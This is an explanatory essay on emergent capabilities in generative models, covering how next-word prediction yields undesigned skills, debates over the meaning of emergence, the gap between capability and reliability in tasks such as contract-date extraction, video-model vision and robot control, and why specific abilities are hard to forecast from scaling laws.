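# Emergent capabilities in generative models and how to find the tasks a model is reliable for

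## What are emergent capabilities, and what does it mean to be reliable for a task?

An emergent capability is something a machine-learning model can do that nobody designed it to do. The term is mostly used for generative models, which produce text, images or video and learn by predicting missing or upcoming parts of existing examples. The models behind chatbots and coding assistants can translate, summarise, calculate and write programs, even though their developers trained them only to make such predictions. It is usually harder to find out whether a model does one of these tasks well enough to depend on than whether it can do it at all.

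### What next-word prediction teaches

For text, the exercise is next-word prediction. (Strictly, most models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The model receives a stretch of real text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the word that really came next gets a higher probability. Training repeats this over billions of words. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

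p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Training usually minimises the average of −log p over the words that actually occurred, where p is the probability the model gave each word. If the model gave the right word a probability of 0.5, the loss for that word is 0.69; at a probability of 0.01, it is 4.6. This training objective has no separate term for skills such as French or arithmetic.

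Training text contains examples of many tasks. For instance, a web page might quote someone who dislikes the word "perfume" and prefers the French word, "parfum". A model that knows no French will give "parfum" a low probability, which increases its training loss. The same applies to the number after "48 plus 76 is", or the code below a comment describing what it should do. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) presents passages from the training data that contain translations, and conjectures that a large enough model would begin to learn the tasks shown in ordinary text "in order to better predict them".

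A short argument supports the conjecture. A translation exercise can be written as one sequence containing an instruction, an English sentence and its French version. A model that predicts the whole sequence as well as possible also predicts the French part as well as possible, which is all that a purpose-built translation system is trained to do. This holds for a perfect predictor, but real models are far from perfect. A task that rarely appears on the web adds almost nothing to the average loss, so a model can train well overall and still learn that task badly.

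### GPT-2 and GPT-3

Until about 2019, people usually got a machine to do a language task by training it on thousands of labelled examples. OpenAI's GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, was an early sign that this task-specific training might be unnecessary. Radford and colleagues trained it on about 8 million web documents, then gave it tasks as text to continue. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:" after a news article. To get a translation, they wrote a few example sentences, each joined to its translation by an equals sign, then a new sentence and another equals sign.

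The French result surprised Radford and colleagues because they had filtered out pages in other languages, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French. GPT-2 still scored 11.5 translating French into English on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a 100-point scale. At the time, the best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5. The summaries barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article, though removing the "TL;DR:" cue made them clearly worse. They called GPT-2's performance "far from use-able".

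GPT-3 followed a year later with 175 billion parameters. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it, without changing its parameters, on prompts containing an instruction alone (zero-shot), one worked example (one-shot) or as many examples as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). Its BLEU score for French-to-English translation rose from 21.2 with the instruction alone to 33.7 with one example and 39.2 with 64. They also tested it on several kinds of arithmetic, using 2,000 random problems for each. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got all the two-digit additions right, 80.2% of the three-digit ones, about a quarter of the four-digit ones and roughly a tenth of the five-digit ones. Memorised answers cannot account for much of this, since a search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions.

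It was unclear why giving a model a few examples in a prompt works, and Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from them or recognises one it has met in training. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed an answer closer to recognition. Real documents are coherent, so to predict the fourth line of a list that pairs people with birthplaces, it helps to have worked out from the first three what the list is about. A prompt with several examples looks like such a document, and the model infers the shared pattern. They reproduced the effect on a small artificial dataset with this kind of coherence. They also found that larger models made better use of the examples even when their next-word predictions were no better, which makes it harder to infer a model's abilities from its performance on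 the training objective.

### Two meanings of "emergent", and an objection to both

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021), the report that gave general-purpose models the name "foundation models", uses "emergence" broadly to mean that a system's behaviour is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". According to the report, emergence had been growing for decades. Early machine learning systems learned how to do a task, deep learning systems also learned which features of the input matter, and GPT-3 had capabilities that nobody had trained for or expected, such as learning from a prompt.

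A year later, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave "emergent" a narrower meaning. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. Performance stays near chance up to some model size and then climbs. In three-digit addition, a standard example, the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got less than a tenth of the problems right. "Sudden emergence" is a clearer name for this. The definition is still in use, although *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the suddenness may be an effect of how researchers score the answers.

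An ability can fit one meaning of "emergent" without fitting the other. GPT-3's ability to translate was undesigned, but it improved smoothly with model size. Wei and colleagues describe an ability that was intended but, on their evidence, sudden. Developers trained models to follow instructions, which made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and helped only much larger ones. Another group soon got the same benefit in smaller models of a different design. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, counted at least four uses of "emergent properties" in the field. One of them, which would exclude GPT-2's French, requires that the training data contained nothing relevant to the property. That is a much stronger claim than that nobody planned it.

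Complexity scientists object that none of this is emergence. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) reserve the word for cases where a system reorganises so that a new, simpler description predicts what it does. In fluid dynamics, for example, an engineer can work with pressure and total mass and ignore the individual molecules. Neither novelty nor a jump in performance is enough. A half-written program may do nothing useful until someone adds the last loop, but nobody would call its sudden success emergence. Engineers build many abilities into a pocket calculator, and training on enormous amounts of human text may be a roundabout way of building abilities into a model. Showing emergence would require evidence from inside the network. Krakauer and colleagues discuss a model trained only on moves in the board game Othello, which seemed to have formed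 an internal picture of the board, but they note that later work described this as a large collection of rules of thumb.

This point probably comes too late to change the vocabulary, but it matters for reliability. If someone could show that a model adds by a general procedure of carrying digits, we would have reason to expect correct answers on sums that nobody had tested. Brown and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 often went wrong by failing to carry a 1, and took this as a sign that it was actually calculating. That may be right, but its accuracy fell from 100% on two-digit sums to about 10% on five-digit sums, which suggests that any general procedure it used did not work well. Unless we know how a model produces its answers, its score on some sums is evidence about similar sums and little else.

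### Finding the dates in a contract

Suppose a company wants a model to read its contracts and report when each was signed, when it takes effect and when it expires. This kind of problem is a task, and one particular contract with its dates is an instance of the task. A benchmark is a fixed set of test instances with a rule for scoring the answers. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) worked with dozens of legal experts to build *CUAD*, the best-known benchmark for contracts, which contains over 13,000 expert annotations.

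Someone pastes a supply agreement into a model, and it returns three correct dates. If luck can be ruled out, this shows a capability, meaning that the model can do the task at least sometimes, under suitable conditions. Reliability is a stronger claim, that the model gets the task right nearly every time, on repeated runs and under harmless changes such as a reworded request or a different page layout. The first success is only weak evidence that the model will handle other contracts correctly. The next one may set its end date as the third anniversary of the effective date, or tie it to a company's fiscal year. It may also have no expiry date, in which case the model should say so.

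An extraction system's score on one set of documents can be a poor guide to its score on another. In *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025), Han and Jalagam of Box, a document-management software company, tested a system on eight fields from the contract dataset CUAD, including the agreement, effective and expiration dates. With one of Google's 2024 models, the system reached an F1 score of 0.82. F1 combines the share of extracted values that are correct with the share of correct values that the system found. On Box's own collection of leases, the same model and method scored 0.43. The lease test covered more than forty fields, so harder questions may explain part of the drop.

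Newer models still show a gap between being able to do a task and doing it reliably. *LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) tested four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, on 510 contracts and 41 types of clause. The models did best on clauses about dates and periods, but even when they correctly detected such a clause, what they extracted conflicted with the experts' annotation in 29 to 35% of cases. Over all clause types, they reported 8 to 19% of absent clauses as present. Another AI model judged the answers by a strict standard, and most of the errors it marked across all clause types concerned a clause's scope, so a fair number of the conflicts in date clauses may not be wrong dates in a way that would matter to a lawyer. Stronger models have also come out since. Still, all four models could extract dates, and these error rates were too high for anyone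 to rely on them without checking their work.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats a model's ability on a problem as its probability of solving it. Near zero, the model can't be expected to solve the problem. Above some chosen threshold, it solves the problem reliably, and in between, a correct answer may be a lucky guess. Many problems can fall in this middle range. According to *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, solved 28% of a set of programming problems on the first attempt and 72% when it had a hundred attempts. The extra attempts are useful to programmers because automatic tests can pick out a program that works. There is no such test for contract dates, so finding the right answer among a hundred candidates means reading the contract, which is the work the company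 wanted to avoid.

How high the threshold should be depends on how the system will be used. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that unpredictable failures on one task in ten may be tolerable when a person checks the system's work, but not when it runs on its own. They also stress that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its limits. A simple script that reads one standard form and rejects everything else might serve the company better than a model that handles most contracts.

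### The promise and the testing burden

With a general model, the company can start right away. It can describe the task in a sentence, without annotating contracts or training a model, and use the same model to draft letters or sort complaints. Bommasani and colleagues expected large gains in fields such as medicine and law, where labelled data for any one task are scarce. Wei and colleagues thought it likely that nobody knows the full range of tasks a language model can do when prompted.

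Labelled data also used to show how often a system failed. A team that trained a system for one task would set some examples aside and measure the error rate on them before anyone relied on the result. A user who writes a prompt doesn't need labelled examples, and so has no measured error rate. Somebody then has to build a test for each use. Bommasani and colleagues write that even the models' makers lack a clear picture of when they fail or what they are capable of. Because many products adapt the same few models, one undetected flaw can reach all of them. Existing benchmarks also cover less than their size suggests. Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, checked the 102 contracts that CUAD reserves for testing and found that only nine of its 41 clause types had at least 30 contracts with the clause and 30 without. Even a model that got all 30 right could have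 a true error rate of nearly 10%.

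## How well do generative models do tasks they were not trained for?

GPT-2's scraps of French suggested that a text predictor could pick up tasks from ordinary text. Video generators learn from footage in a similar way. Given a first frame and a description, they produce plausible next frames, and many computer vision problems fit this format. For example, to find the edges in a photograph, a user can supply it as the first frame and ask for a video in which the outlines turn black and everything else fades away. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues tried this with Veo 3, Google's 2025 video model, in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), using tasks for which engineers normally build separate systems.

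### What Veo 3 could do

Wiedemer and colleagues generated 18,384 videos without retraining or adjusting the models for any task. They used 744 of the videos to survey 62 tasks, with twelve attempts at each, and judged whether each video solved the problem themselves. They used the other 17,640 to measure performance on seven tasks, mostly comparing Veo 3 with its predecessor, Veo 2.

Veo 3's results in the survey varied widely by task. It sharpened a blurred photograph in all twelve attempts and drew the edges of a scene in eleven. It filled in a small sudoku eight times, got a mouse through a maze to some cheese twice, and popped numbered bubbles in the right order once. It failed some tasks in every attempt. It couldn't tie two ropes together, and when it had to shade a scene by distance, it only separated the foreground from the background.

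Wiedemer and colleagues take a success rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability, and a rate close to one as a sign that it solves the task reliably whatever the random seed (the number that makes each attempt come out differently). This is close to the distinction between capability and reliability in the contract example, but it covers reliability only across seeds, because the twelve attempts at a task usually began with the same picture and prompt. A perfect score for deblurring shows that Veo 3 can repeatedly sharpen the photograph it was tested on, but is much weaker evidence that it can sharpen others. Even for that photograph, twelve successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of about 20%.

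The seven measured tasks used more images, typically 50 for each test. One was image editing, where Veo 3 preserved details well but tended to move the camera or animate people when it should have kept them still. These are some results from the other six:

| Task | Veo 3 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting edges (F1 score, best of ten tries) | 0.77 | 0.90 for a specialised system |
| Outlining objects in easy photographs (overlap with the correct outlines, best of ten tries) | 0.74 | 0.73 for Nano Banana, Google's image editor |
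| Lining up all the animals in a picture, from one to nine | up to 93% within ten tries | 69% for guessing the number |
| Solving 5×5 mazes | 78% within ten tries | 14% for Veo 2 |
| Completing a random pattern so that it is symmetrical | 68% on one try, with the best of ten prompts | 4% with the worst prompt |
| Completing analogies that involve rotation or reflection | below 33% | 33% for guessing |

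Veo 3 does much better than Veo 2, and its edge detection score probably understates what it can do, because it lost marks for tracing leaves and tyre treads that the human annotators had left out.

The "within ten tries" figures (pass@10) are less useful to someone who wants to rely on the model. As with the contract dates, a user picking the best of ten edge maps has no correct answer to compare them against. A model could score 78% on mazes by solving any maze about one time in seven, or by always solving 78% of mazes and never solving the rest. The animal score is also less impressive than it looks, because ten random guesses at a number from one to nine include the right one 69% of the time.

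Taking the most common answer from several attempts didn't always improve accuracy. When Wiedemer and colleagues did this with Veo 3 on rotation and reflection analogies, accuracy fell as they added attempts. Veo 3 did rotate and reflect objects, but consistently around the wrong axis, so agreement between attempts was a misleading sign of correctness.

The wording of the prompt mattered at least as much. For the symmetry task, Wiedemer and colleagues compared ten prompts that all asked for the same thing. The best one began "Instantly reflect this pattern along the central, vertical axis", and others asked for an animation or a time-lapse of an artist at work. The gap between the best and worst prompts was 40 percentage points for familiar shapes and 64 for random patterns. With only 25 grids of each kind, small differences between prompts mean little, but chance can't explain gaps this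 large.

Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that their scores are a lower bound on what Veo 3 can do, since a better prompt may exist. That is reasonable for capability, but the scores may overstate reliability. The researchers chose their prompts carefully, and a user who describes the task in another sensible way may get far worse results.

### Which part of the system solved the problem?

Google's service uses a language model to rewrite each prompt before Veo 3 receives it. Wiedemer and colleagues treated the two models as one system and accepted that the language model had probably solved the sudoku. To check some of the other tasks, they gave the images to Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's language models, and found that it could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry puzzles or a robot navigation task. This is decent evidence that Veo 3 solved those three itself, but most of the 62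 tasks remain unchecked.

Later experiments gave more reason to worry that prompt rewriters supply the answers. *Thinking with Video* (2025) reports that the accuracy of Wan 2.5, a video model, dropped to nearly zero on written reasoning problems when its rewriter was switched off. In *Pixel is All You Need*, Chu, Shi and colleagues (2026) printed questions on an image with an empty answer box and asked image and video generators to fill it in. The questions ranged from copying a word to arithmetic and general knowledge. With a rewriter, the video generator MiniMax-H3 got 98.3% right. When the researchers deleted only the answer from the rewritten prompt, its score fell to zero, as did the score of every other generator they could test this way.

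So the generators were writing out answers that a language model had already found. But Chu and colleagues tested questions printed on a card, and their result doesn't show that a language model also detected the edges or solved the mazes for Veo 3. A detailed edge map would be hard to put into a text prompt.

Users of the service may not care which component finds the answer, as long as it is right. But a test of the service also covers the prompt rewriter, so the results may no longer hold if the provider changes the rewriter. *From Evaluation to Enhancement* (2026) reports that rewarding a prompt rewriter for correct solutions and two other qualities slightly raised the video model Wan2.2's score on a reasoning benchmark, from 2.44 to 2.58 out of 4.

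### A more sceptical test

That benchmark, MME-CoF, comes from *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which followed soon after the Veo 3 paper and reached a less favorable conclusion. Experts picked 59 problems in 12 categories, including geometry, physics, charts and medical images. Six models each generated six videos per problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the results from 0 to 4 on five criteria, such as whether the video followed the instructions and whether the picture stayed stable.

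No model's average score reached 2. OpenAI's Sora-2 had the highest average, at 1.72, and the main version of Veo 3 scored 1.45. The models did best on stability, and none scored above 0.6 for following instructions, which means the videos looked fine but mostly didn't do what the prompt asked.

Guo and colleagues also examined Veo 3's attempts case by case. It could find a handbag that stood out, but often missed small objects in a cluttered scene. It sometimes followed a short path correctly, but took wrong turns on long, branching ones. When it had to connect points in a given order, it often drew a pleasing symmetrical figure instead. It distorted the organs in medical images when it zoomed in. They concluded that video models were "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own, but might be useful alongside other systems.

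These scores are rough. There are only about five problems per category, the grader is itself a language model, and a score that mixes correctness with steady camerawork can't be converted into a success rate. The experts also took many of their cases from benchmarks designed to be difficult. Still, the findings agree with the Veo 3 study more than the two titles suggest. Both studies found that Veo 3 handled some short, visually simple tasks but failed on longer or more exact ones. Wiedemer and colleagues were more impressed by the speed of improvement, and expected video models to replace most specialised vision systems once they are cheap and reliable enough. Guo and colleagues asked whether the models available at the time were dependable, and concluded that they were not.

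### Training a video generator to see

Besides prompting, further training can draw on what a video generator has learned. In *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) further trained Wan 2.1, an openly available generator, to produce depth maps, outlines and other kinds of visual analysis. The resulting model, GenCeption, takes a text prompt that specifies the task. Most of the extra training data was artificial, including 7,500 computer-generated videos of moving people.

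GenCeption did well at estimating depth and the direction each surface faces, two tasks that Veo 3 had failed when researchers only prompted it. On scenes from an animated film, GenCeption's estimates of surface direction were off by 29.3 degrees on average, compared with 30.3 for the best specialised system tested. On the same film, a version trained only for depth had a relative error of 13.0%, compared with 14.5% for the leading specialised system, VGGT-Ω. VGGT-Ω was more accurate on two other depth tests, and on one of them GenCeption's error was more than twice as large. The version of GenCeption that handled several tasks was also somewhat worse at depth than the depth-only version.

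VGGT-Ω's developers used around 3 million training videos, while Wang and colleagues used about 8,000 for depth, so most of what GenCeption needed must already have been in the generator. A network that started with random parameters learned almost nothing from the same data. Wang and colleagues also used the 7,500 artificial videos to train two other kinds of video model that had not learned by generating video. The best of these had an average depth error of 15.4%, compared with 12.2% for a Wan model of similar size.

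This suggests that Veo 3 failed to draw a depth map partly because of how it was prompted. The inference is uncertain because Veo 3 and Wan 2.1 are different models. GenCeption's depth maps are also not an example of an unplanned ability, since people trained it to draw them. However, researchers have measured its error rate on each task.

### Language models with a robot body

Controlling a robot is very different from predicting text. In July 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a set of experiments that connected chat models to simulated and real robots in several ways. The models' performance depended heavily on how they were connected. When a model had to direct a robot arm's movements itself, the best one completed 5.5% of a set of kitchen tasks. Models did much better when they could instruct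 a separate network already trained to move the arm, but the pair still did worse overall than that network alone. No model got a collapsed humanoid robot back on its feet.

By November the strongest models could do much more with a humanoid, at least in simulation. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tests models on ten household and industrial tasks. A model gets five practice episodes for each task and may keep only the notes and code it writes. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting and layout. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43, and another OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Sol, in 41.

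GPT-6.2 Astra's total of 61 successes in 100 episodes is a poor description of what it can do, because its success rate depended on the task. It succeeded in all 30 episodes of playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrives on a conveyor, but in only 31 of the other 70. Some tasks were too hard for all the models. Across 90 episodes, the models together put five dishes in the dishwasher rack and no laundry in the washing machine.

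This is better evidence of reliability than Veo 3's perfect scores in the 62-task survey, because each of the ten episodes was a new instance of the task. But ten episodes is a small sample, and a simulated conveyor tolerates more error than a factory does.

General models have also begun to compete with systems built for robots. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), language models now hold the top two places in an index of robot-control benchmarks, ahead of every dedicated system. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it has some commercial interest in the field appearing active. Its data on consistency are more useful. On five benchmarks it has tracked since January 2025, the best system now completes 43% of the tasks at least 80% of the time, up from 25% three months earlier. That is fast progress, but the best system still misses this fairly modest standard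 on most tasks.

### Were the models trained for it after all?

A task that a model was "not trained for" may still appear in its training data. Wiedemer and colleagues write that, of the classic vision tasks they tried, video models are explicitly trained only to remove noise. But web footage presumably includes cartoons of mice in mazes and drawing tutorials. Veo 3 outlined objects better against a green background than a white one (0.74 versus 0.66), and Wiedemer and colleagues suggest that the many green-screen videos in the world may be the reason. They report no search of Veo 3's training data like the one for GPT-3's arithmetic.

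Chu and colleagues' work gives the objection some support, because in their experiments the ability appeared only in models trained for it. Existing generators could not do arithmetic on an image without help from a language model, and further training barely helped. Chu and colleagues then trained small image-only models from scratch on written problems. One with 130 million parameters, which wrote out its steps frame by frame, solved 78.6% of word problems it had not seen before.

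The objection is stronger still for language models. GPT-3 had little training beyond next-word prediction, but developers now also train models on particular kinds of task, such as following instructions, solving mathematical problems and writing code. A model that drives a robot by writing programs is using a skill its developers worked hard to train. Its training data also contains plenty of arithmetic problems and chess puzzles. Berman and colleagues describe the chat models they tested as having no robotics training. Anthropic can know this about Claude, but outsiders can't easily check it for any company's models.

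One way to test a model on an unfamiliar task is to invent one. Standard control problems, such as balancing a pendulum, appear often in training text, so Berman and colleagues designed a game called TwinFlipper that no model could have seen. The player operates pinball flippers and tries to keep a ball in the air. Every model did badly when it had to choose each movement directly. When the models could write a control program and revise it, the newer ones generally did better. Their first attempts were hardly better than those of older models, but they were better at learning from what went wrong.

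ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a larger example, using a collection of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the goal and the rules. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. It turned each game into a set of logical rules and made up its own shorthand to keep track of play. Developers may well train models to explore new games in general, but that is different from training them on these particular games.

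If this is right, fewer abilities count as surprises. GPT-6.2 Astra's success on the abacus looks like a new combination of skills that OpenAI mostly intended it to have. But nobody planned how far the training carries over. Wang and colleagues trained GenCeption's depth estimation on artificial data, much of it videos of a single person, and found that it also worked on real footage of animals and of several people at once. Training can also carry over less well than expected. Fitting a part onto a cart and putting a plate in a dishwasher both involve picking something up and setting it down in the right place. GPT-6.2 Astra does the first perfectly but is unreliable at the second, which would have been hard to guess from a list of what it had learned.

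## Can developers predict what a model will be able to do?

Developers can already forecast how well a new model will predict text. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argues that a large model's overall loss is predictable but its particular abilities are not. If developers could tell in advance how well a model would load a dishwasher or read a contract, they would know which uses to test first, and perhaps whether the model was worth training.

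Forecasts of loss rely on scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to small models and extend to larger ones. A common form is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Researchers estimate the other five quantities from small training runs. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink and the loss approaches E, which no amount of scaling removes. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, the usual measure of compute.

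In 2026 Marin, an open research project that trains language models, registered a forecast of the final loss of its largest Delphi model, which has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens (about 10²³ FLOPs). The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss and took 300 times less compute than the training run. But because rare skills hardly affect the average loss, even a forecast this accurate does not predict most of the model's abilities.

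### Are the jumps real?

The argument that developers can't predict a model's capabilities relies largely on the examples of sudden emergence that Wei and colleagues collected. For example, GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition barely rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters, so someone who had tested only those versions would not have foreseen the full-size model's success. Much of the early evidence came from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), the BIG-Bench researchers rated tasks on both how steadily and how abruptly scores rose with model size.

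In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Many benchmarks use exact match, which gives no credit unless the whole answer is right. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is p¹⁰:

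| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten tokens are right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.98 | 0.82 |

If these were four models of increasing size, their exact-match scores would stay near zero for the first two and then jump, even though accuracy per token rose steadily. A small test exaggerates the effect. The weakest model succeeds one time in a thousand, so it would most likely score zero on 200 questions. Quanta Magazine reports that when Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo gave credit for partly correct sums, larger models got progressively more digits right, and the jump in addition scores disappeared.

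This probably explains many of the jumps, but someone who wants to add numbers still needs every digit to be right. Exact match is therefore the right way to score addition, and for this user the ability does appear late and suddenly. Even in the last row of the table, nearly one answer in five is wrong, which is too many. To get 99% of ten-token answers right, a model needs an accuracy per token of about 0.999. Longer answers are harder still, and at 0.98 per token a model gets a 100-token answer completely right only 13% of the time.

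If accuracy per token rises smoothly, forecasters can extend that trend and convert the result into an exact-match score, but the conversion magnifies errors. For a ten-token answer, if the true accuracy per token is 0.90 and the forecast is 0.93, the exact-match forecast is 48% when the true figure is 35%. The conversion also assumes that errors are independent, but a model that fails to carry a 1 may get several digits wrong at once.

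Some jumps also remain when the scoring changes. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) scored models by the probability they gave to the correct answer, which has no all-or-nothing step. They still found a flat stretch followed by a climb on two multiple-choice benchmarks, the exam-style MMLU and CommonsenseQA. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a network needs a minimum number of layers to solve. Smaller networks lack the ability altogether, so a different scoring rule would not reveal it.

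### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast

Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast even though each answer is only one letter or phrase, so the ten-token argument doesn't apply. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for the reason by tracing how scores are calculated, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. A model first gives the correct option some probability among all the text it could produce. The scorer then drops everything except the listed options, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and marks the question correct if the right option has the highest probability.

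Performance becomes harder to predict from training compute at each step of turning a model's raw probabilities into a score. On ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the log-probability of the correct option had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. Rescaling the probabilities to count only the listed options cut that share to about 40%, and marking each answer right or wrong reduced it further.

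Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on how the model spreads probability across the wrong options. On a question with four options, a model that gives the correct one a probability of 0.4 answers correctly if the wrong options have 0.2 each, but incorrectly if one of them has all the remaining 0.6. A forecast of the score therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options too, question by question. For example, as a model grows, it might learn that a question about a capital needs the name of a large city before it learns which city, and so become more confident in a wrong answer for a while. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together as compute increased, but the probability on wrong options could vary by several orders of magnitude for the same probability on the right one. These fluctuations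 don't cancel out over a whole test.

This makes it less likely that a smoother scoring rule will make abilities predictable. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried the Brier score, which uses the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. It did not restore the lost predictability, because it too depends on the probabilities given to the wrong options.

### Does an ability appear at a particular loss?

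Another explanation ties abilities to the loss a model has reached. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Du and colleagues claimed in 2024 that abilities become predictable only once the loss falls below a certain threshold. Snell and colleagues found results that fit this view when they compared checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Checkpoints of different sizes but the same loss did about equally well on MMLU and on GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems. A small model after long training can therefore match a larger one after short training, and accuracy starts to climb at roughly the same loss in both.

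Developers can forecast loss, so the relation between loss and ability should make abilities easier to forecast too. But they still have to find the threshold for each task, and the obvious way is to watch a model cross it. The relation also depends on the data. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared models trained on two different collections of web text. Which collection looked better on the question-answering benchmark CoQA depended on whether loss was measured on web pages or computer code.

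### The part that luck plays

Most scaling studies train only one or a few models of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small models. Those of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, written in a format that made addition easier, and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into two clusters, one that did well and one that did badly. The share that did well grew with model size.

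Gradual change of this kind can look like a jump. If 30% of training runs succeed at one size, 50% at the next and 70% at the third, a researcher who trains one model of each size may well see two failures and a success, and conclude that the ability appears at the third size. Zhao and colleagues found both abrupt and fairly steady trends in their data, depending on which seed they followed. The two clusters remained when they replaced exact match with a smooth measure of error. They also found a true minimum size for the ability, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

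Repeating this with large models would cost too much. Zhao and colleagues instead made 80 copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an openly available language model. They gave each copy new random values in its last layer and trained it further on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. Some copies then scored close to zero on MMLU, while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. The two groups differed mainly in whether they gave valid answers at all. With 1.5 billion parameters, every copy scored around 25% or higher. These results are decent evidence that luck affects whether a model picks up a format, but weaker evidence that it affects whether a model acquires knowledge or reasoning skills.

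Luck also affects when a model learns a task during training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, an open family of models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one test, a model had to continue a repeated string of digits. Some runs of the smaller models never learned to. All the runs with 160 million or 410 million parameters did, but at different points in training, and the larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability a model assigned to the right digit stayed very low, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next.

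Baherwani and colleagues traced the jump to attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on. When they copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump into the checkpoint just before it, the earlier checkpoint could do most of what the later one could. This is closer than any benchmark score to the internal evidence that Krakauer and colleagues wanted, although it comes from very small models and very simple tasks.

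Several of these explanations may apply to the same task. If luck matters as much in large models, a developer needs to know both how likely a training run is to produce an ability and how well the model will perform if it does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that testing an intermediate checkpoint gives limited assurance about the final model if a little more training can bring a new ability.

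### How often simple trends work

Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related accuracy to loss. Performance improved smoothly enough for a simple curve to fit on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance fell as models improved, changed direction, jumped, or showed no clear trend. Some of this irregularity came from the experimental setup. CommonsenseQA scores moved up and down in one project and followed a clean curve in another. The two projects shared some training data but differed in details such as the number of answer options. Another benchmark, BoolQ, showed no trend in one project, apparently because its models were too similar in loss for one to appear.

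Later results are more encouraging. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) finds that a simple power law relates compute to the logarithm of accuracy when the ratio of training tokens to parameters is fixed. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network trained on the records of openly available models. The network uses a model's accuracy so far and its loss on individual tokens to forecast its later accuracy on 66 tasks. Its average error is 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for an S-shaped curve.

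An average error of 2% and a success rate of 39% can both be correct because they measure different things. If scores on a task barely change, the task has no useful trend, but a forecast of "no change" will be nearly right. A low average error is weak evidence about the cases that matter most to a developer, in which accuracy is about to change a lot.

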